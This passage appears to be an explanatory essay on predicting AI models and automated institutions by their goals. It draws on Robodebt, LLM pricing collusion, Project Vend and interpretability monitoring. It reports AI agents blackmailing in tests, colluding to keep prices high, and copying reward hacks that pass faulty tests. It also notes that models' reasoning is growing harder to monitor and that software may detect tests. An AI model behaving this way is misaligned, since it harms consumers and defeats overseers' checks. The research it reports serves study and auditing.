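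Training on situations like the tests improved the test results but didn't reduce misbehavior in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. The descriptions "it resists this kind of temptation" and "it has good values" had predicted the same test results, much as "get the coin" and "go to the end of the level" had predicted the same behavior in CoinRun.

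The effects of training may not usually carry over broadly to new settings. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Someone predicting Claude's behavior in an unfamiliar setting should therefore give its usual character some weight, but less than they would give a person's.

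Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, takes a more extreme view. He imagines a multiplication program that looks up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Even if the program passes 120 tests, we have no reason to trust its next answer, because the only theory of the program is the table itself. Worden thinks the same is true of large neural networks, because the only theory of one would be a list of its billions of weights.

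But some theories of what a network does are short, such as "it tries to do what the prompt asks". By Worden's own standard, we should believe a theory if it accounts for more bits of data than it takes to state, and a short theory of a model's goals can meet that standard. He is right that no such theory guarantees safe behavior. The assumption that KataGo plays superb Go also met the standard, until an opponent searched for positions where the program failed.

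### Reading a model's thoughts as text

The model's internal activity can provide more evidence about its beliefs and goals. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain fully how networks work by breaking them into parts, but Lindsey reported that this had proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text was working better, and Anthropic was already using such tools to monitor its models, though they weren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team had also turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

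Translation is easier, probably in part because it can leave so much out. A full account has to describe how billions of weights interact, while a monitor may only need to report that the model suspects it is being tested. The intentional description determines which details this lossy compression keeps. One such tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that filters out some of the noise and more reliably picks up the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Even this version produces a list of concepts, not the whole propositions that Chalmers wants to record.

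These tools are becoming more important because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Where the intentional stance predicts best

The evidence for the intentional stance is strongest within a single conversation that gives the model a clear task. In mazes with only one route, GPT-OSS-20B made the right move 67 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. An observer who knows its goal needs a little under one and a half bits to record each move, instead of two. In open grids it never made a wrong move, but the mechanical rule "step closer to the goal square" would have predicted its moves equally well. The goal is most useful to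 an observer when there are obstacles, as with the walker in the hall.

The best way to predict a trained character depends on what the observer has already seen. If researchers have run the same blackmail test hundreds of times, the measured rate of blackmail is a better forecast than any description of Claude's values. In a new situation that resembles the character's training, "it will try to be helpful and honest" is easy to predict and probably right. That prediction is much less reliable when the model has a different name, unfamiliar tools or a prompt that reads like fiction. The design-stance assumption that the model will continue the text in a familiar way may predict better in those cases. It is also the better guide to the weights as a whole, since no single set of beliefs fits all the characters they can produce.

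As a task gets longer, knowing a model's goal also becomes less useful for predicting which mistake it will make, because its errors vary more from one attempt to the next. The tower-building models nearly always chose a sensible approach, but an observer who expected them to carry it out carefully would have been wrong about many of the details. Most of these measurements come from since-replaced models, and newer ones may stay on course for longer. None of these studies compared an intentional prediction with a mechanical one on the same long task.

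## Automated institutions as believers and goal-seekers

People often attribute beliefs and goals to organizations. A newspaper reports that a bank expects interest rates to fall or that a ministry wants shorter waiting lists, and readers use this to predict what the bank or ministry will do. They can do the same with an automated institution, an organization in which software makes most of the decisions and people set or supervise the rules. But they can also predict the institution from its members' goals or from the rules those members follow, so attributing a goal to the whole institution has to be compared with these two methods.

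### Why philosophers attribute beliefs to organizations

In *Organizations as true believers*, Tollefsen (2002) applied the interpretationist view of belief to organizations. In a companion paper, *Collective intentionality and the social sciences*, she criticized other philosophers for either dismissing talk of group beliefs as metaphor or explaining it through the beliefs of individual members. She argued that certain groups literally are intentional agents.

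Christian List and Philip Pettit stressed in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group's view can differ from the view of most of its members. Suppose three managers agree that they should buy a safety guard for a machine only if the machine is dangerous and the guard would work.

| | Is the machine dangerous? | Would the guard work? | Should we buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
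| Manager 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Manager 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager's views are consistent, but the majority views contradict one another. If the managers vote only on the two reasons and draw the conclusion from those votes, the committee will buy a guard that most of its members oppose. If they vote only on the purchase, the committee will reject the guard even though most members accept each reason for buying it. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule that treats all members alike and decides every question in the same way can guarantee consistent results for every combination of opinions.

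If the committee votes on the reasons, someone who knows only that two managers oppose the guard will wrongly predict that the committee won't buy it. Someone who assumes the committee believes that the machine is dangerous and the guard would work will predict the purchase correctly. They can also guess what the committee will do next, such as train staff to use the guard. An observer who knows every manager's opinions and the voting rule can predict the purchase without referring to the committee's beliefs, but needs more information.

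Critics reply that group minds are useful fictions, much as lawyers treat a company as a person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* answers that although false descriptions can sometimes explain things, explanatory power is some evidence that a description isn't simply false. It adds that one can deny that group beliefs are just metaphors without believing in a collective mind that has them. Dennett's comparison of beliefs to centers of gravity allows for this, since a center of gravity is not an extra part of the object.

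In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen objects that group beliefs often don't help with prediction, because members have reasons to misreport their own beliefs. In one example, a manager on a three-member committee thinks a machine is dangerous but opposes a purchase that depends on the committee finding it dangerous. He can stop the purchase by voting that the machine is safe. The committee then holds that the machine is safe, although two of its members think it is dangerous.

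Groups can also reach the wrong conclusion without anyone lying. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four AI agents discussed two options and voted. The facts known to all four agents favored the wrong option, while the facts favoring the right one were divided among them. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

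These cases are a problem for Dennett's rule that a system believes the relevant truths available to it. The group has the truth in some sense, but its procedure doesn't combine the pieces. If the committee acts on the beliefs recorded in its minutes, an observer can still use them to predict what it will do, but can't work out those beliefs from what the members know.

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) compares organizations with AI systems. Both can pursue goals without being human, and both raise the question of who is responsible for what they do. An automated institution combines the two, so observers have to consider its voting rules and reporting lines as well as its software.

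### Is a system's purpose what it does?

Official statements are a poor guide to an institution's goals. Stafford Beer, a British theorist of management and control systems, said that "the purpose of a system is what it does". Dash (2024), in *Systems*, defends this as a starting point and suggests we assume that an institution's results are exactly what its designers intended.

In 2025, Scott Alexander criticized the saying "the purpose of a system is what it does" on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Taken literally, the saying implies that a cancer hospital's purpose is to cure two-thirds of its patients, and that the New York bus system's purpose is to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. Alexander argued that the hospital tries to cure as many patients as it can, but curing cancer is hard.

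Many readers defended the weaker claim that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider whether it is succeeding at a hidden one. In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander agreed, but he objected that Beer's wording presents a hidden purpose as the only possible explanation.

Applying the intervention test to the institution would help here, because the rival purposes predict different behavior when circumstances change. Suppose a new drug could cure three-quarters of the hospital's patients. A hospital that aims to cure as many people as possible will use it, while one that aims to cure exactly two-thirds will withhold it from some patients.

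The literal version of Beer's saying can't be used to make such predictions, because if a system's purpose is everything it does, stating the purpose takes as many bits as recording the behavior. The hidden-purpose version can be tested. If a welfare office secretly wants to discourage applicants, it should turn down a clearer application form even when someone else offers to pay for it, whereas an office that merely lacks money should accept.

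### Robodebt and the averaging rule

Robodebt was an automated scheme for recovering welfare payments that the Australian government believed it had overpaid. It began in 2015 and covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. By November 2019, it had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) found that the scheme was inaccurate and broke the law on how to calculate income.

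The scheme compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income people had reported while receiving benefits. According to the Commission's account, which Self-Employed Australia reproduces, if a person didn't reply or couldn't explain a discrepancy, the department divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights under review. It then treated this average as the person's actual income in each fortnight.

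A simplified example shows how this went wrong. Suppose a benefit pays unemployed people $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for each dollar they earn above $100 in that fortnight. Someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year without claiming, then loses the job and claims $500 in each of the other 13 fortnights. They were entitled to every payment and owe nothing, but the formula spreads their $26,000 income evenly over 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 a fortnight. On that income the benefit would have been only $50, so the formula produces an overpayment of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total.

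| Earnings during the year | Real debt | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|
| $400 every fortnight, reported correctly | $0 | $0 |
| $400 every fortnight, none of it reported | $3,900 | $3,900 |
| $2,000 for 13 fortnights, benefits claimed only in the other 13 | $0 | $5,850 |
| $1,000 for 13 fortnights, benefits claimed only in the other 13 | $0 | $2,600 |

The agency's stated aim of recovering real overpayments predicts a debt only in the second row. A wish to raise money predicts that the agency will demand too much, but not from whom. It gives the agency no reason to spare the honest person in the first row, who has the same annual income as the person in the second. The averaging rule predicts who will receive false debts and the exact amounts. It also predicts that they will disappear if the employer gives the correct dates and the department averages only over those 13 fortnights.

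We can compare the three predictions by how many bits each observer needs to record who received a false debt. If 200 of 1,000 recipients did, an observer who trusts the stated aim, and gives each person a 2 percent chance of a false debt, needs about 1,150 bits, more than the 1,000 needed with coin-toss guesses. An observer who suspects the aim is to raise money might correctly expect one false debt in five, without knowing whose, and would need about 720 bits. Someone who applies the averaging rule to people's earnings and is right 95 percent of the time needs about 290, plus a few more to state the rule.

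We can also tell from the rule that casual workers and students were among those most at risk. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy who wrote a report for the Commission, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging assumed stable earnings throughout the year. Casual workers are unlikely to have stable earnings, as are students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year. Since 1980, Australia had amended its social security law more than 20 times to encourage benefit recipients to take part-time and casual work, so the government was encouraging the kind of earnings that its formula handled worst.

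Dennett's rule for attributing beliefs works badly here too. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* explains that the department calculated debts by comparing people's average income with what they had reported while receiving payments. If someone had reported honestly, the department already had the correct figures on file but acted on the average instead.

Goals are more useful for explaining why the scheme lasted. We can't predict from the averaging formula whether officials will keep using it after someone points out the problem. The Royal Commission described public servants going to great lengths to oblige ministers on a "quest for savings", and someone who knew about that pressure could have predicted they would be slow to stop using the formula. But this explanation concerns the aims of particular people. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation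 Myrtleford* (2026) accordingly investigated six individuals whom the Royal Commission had referred.

### Software agents that keep prices high

Unlike Robodebt, which applied a fixed formula, language models can respond to one another. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximize its own firm's long-run profit. The agents saw each other's past prices but couldn't exchange messages.

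If each firm considered only the current round, both would charge 1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92. The agents' prices settled well above 1.47, although nobody had told them to cooperate. The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, and prices averaged 1.79.

Treating the two agents as jointly wanting monopoly profits correctly predicts high prices, but it misses much of what happened when the researchers changed the instructions. Adding a reminder that a lower price usually sells more brought GPT-4's average price down to 1.69. When only one agent had the reminder, it charged less than its rival and earned more. Two agents working for their combined profit would have no reason to undercut each other.

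The members' own goals and expectations predict these results better. Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and its prices rose by about 5 percent of the monopolist's markup. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by about the same amount. So each agent kept its price high partly because of the warnings of retaliation in its notes.

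In other setups, a mechanical rule is enough to predict what agents will do. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied markets in which customers always buy from the cheaper seller. Agents that saw the full history, including their rival's prices, could keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own results, and updated their pricing every 25 rounds, lowered their prices toward cost.

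Bichler and colleagues imitated the second kind of agent with a short search rule that mostly repeats recent prices, favors those that made money, and rarely tries higher ones. In simulations, the rule's final price differed from the agent's by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.033 to 0.074 for the alternatives. The rule did not explain the behavior of the agents that kept prices high, which often wrote in their plans about how the rival would react.

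In one run, a language model and a simple program came to look like a cartel, although the program had no goal and kept no information about its rival. The program raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it one step after a round without one. From the third round, the model matched the program's price. A tie split the customers, so the program counted it as a sale and raised its price again. Both reached the maximum price in round 21.

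Attributing a goal to a group of agents is more useful when the agents make an agreement. When Anthropic gave three to eight competing agents a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. "They want to keep prices above the floor" then describes all the agents at once. But agents without the channel also used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny, so matching prices don't prove an agreement.

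### A shop with an AI chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested whether AI agents could run a real shop. In the first phase, an agent called Claudius, a version of Claude, sold snacks and other goods to Anthropic's staff and lost money. Customers found it especially easy to talk Claudius into selling tungsten cubes below cost. In the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave Claudius a newer model, better tools and a boss, another agent called Seymour Cash.

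Cash set sales targets and announced that nothing would sell at a margin below 50 percent. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, giving up the whole sale each time.

If we assume that the shop wants to make a profit, we can predict how it dealt with ordinary customers in the second phase, when Claudius usually found goods and set sensible prices, but not the refunds. We can predict the refunds if we assume that both agents like to please customers, because an agent that is eager to please will look for another way to be generous when someone restricts discounts. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, so appointing one to supervise the other did little to correct this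 tendency.

Procedures made more difference. Anthropic instructed Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which led to higher prices and more realistic delivery dates. Weeks with negative profit margins became rare. For routine orders, an observer who knew the procedure could have predicted the change better than one who knew only that the shop wanted a profit.

Even a written rule is a poor guide to what software will do if the rule isn't in the text the software is working from. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes Luna, an AI manager at a San Francisco shop, which dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a lateness policy but forgotten it, so the policy couldn't affect its decisions until someone reminded it.

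Even with newer models, expecting an AI-run business to make a profit is unreliable. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 businesses in a test by Andon Labs lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra's businesses did best, losing $89 on average and making no sales. An observer who expected the businesses to make money because that was their goal would have been wrong about all 15. But the test lasted only 77 hours, so it is weak evidence of how such businesses would do over a year.

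### How cheating spreads through a team

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

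When working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record that contained their teammates' code and labeled it as accepted if it passed the tests. In teams, 94 percent of agents cheated when the record showed an accepted cheat, compared with 4 percent when it contained only honest work.

"The team wants its code to pass" is a weak prediction because it applies equally to agents that have seen an accepted cheat and agents that haven't. Suppose half of 1,000 agents have seen one. About 49 percent of the 1,000 will cheat. An observer who treats all the agents alike needs about 1,000 bits to record which ones cheat, while an observer who knows what each agent has seen needs about 285.

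Vaid suggests that the accepted label shows agents what the group tolerates. This explanation attributes to the agents a belief about the group's norms, and it predicts some of the results. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats still cheated. The record also contained working code, so some agents may have copied the method without regarding it as permitted.

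Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw six neighbors' work but no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among the other agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. No single attitude attributed to the whole network could predict this difference. On the next problem every agent followed the rule, which is also evidence against a lasting goal of cheating.

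A team's behavior also depends on which model its members run. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted. The experiments show that someone predicting a team needs to know what its members can see, but they don't measure how often cheating would start in a working company. They covered only programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

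### Keeping automated institutions understandable

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over society without any AI system seizing power. Economies and governments have served people partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers and voters. If software does more of the work, institutions will have less need to respond to what people want. Losing influence in one area can also reduce people's influence in others, for example if automated companies use their wealth to shape the law.

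The same change could make institutions harder to predict. People can often use a tax office's purpose to guess what it will do, partly because its staff share their ideas of what is sensible. A clerk who saw that someone had no income while claiming benefits might have questioned a debt that the averaging formula produced. Without such clerks, the office's purpose becomes a less reliable guide to what it will do, and few members of the public could understand the software well enough to predict its decisions.

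Attributing goals could still help. "This agency should pay people what the law entitles them to" is short enough to remember, and people can use it to identify decisions to challenge. The goal is then a standard for judging the institution as well as a way to predict it. But Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with influence as well as understanding, since people might know exactly what an institution is pursuing and still be unable to change it.

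A goal can also drift too slowly to notice from month to month. Suppose an agency's software at first decides every case by need, then each month switches 1 percent of the cases still decided by need to whatever costs least. After a year it decides 11 percent of cases by cost, and after five years 45 percent. An auditor who compares samples of 1,000 cases from one month to the next will usually see only chance variation, but comparing each sample with the original standard would reveal the change within the first year. Auditors therefore need to keep that standard rather than repeatedly revise their account of the agency's goal to fit its latest decisions.

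Some institutions give a misleading account of their purpose. The Royal Commission described "constant misrepresentation" that Robodebt had not changed how the government assessed income or calculated debts (Coade, 2023). Software can mislead without anyone intending it. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, its answer was no, although agents running GPT-4 had kept prices high in their experiments.

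Auditors can use test cases to check whether a system serves its stated purpose. They could have sent Robodebt the records of an invented worker who earned money for half the year, and compared the result with the correct debt of zero. This works less well if the software can detect a test and treat it differently from a real case.

Rare failures are harder to find because they hardly affect how well a goal predicts. Suppose an agency makes ten million yes-or-no decisions a year, half of them yes, and its stated goal correctly predicts all but one in 10,000. Recording the exceptions takes about 15,000 bits, compared with ten million for the full list of decisions. By this measure the goal describes the agency very well, even though 1,000 people a year receive a wrong decision.

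If an error occurs in one in 10,000 cases, a random sample of 1,000 cases has about a 90 percent chance of containing none. An auditor would need to check about 30,000 cases and find no errors to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in 10,000. Searching for difficult cases is more efficient, as it was with KataGo. Auditors can also use complaints to direct the search, since people who receive a false debt usually know which months they worked.
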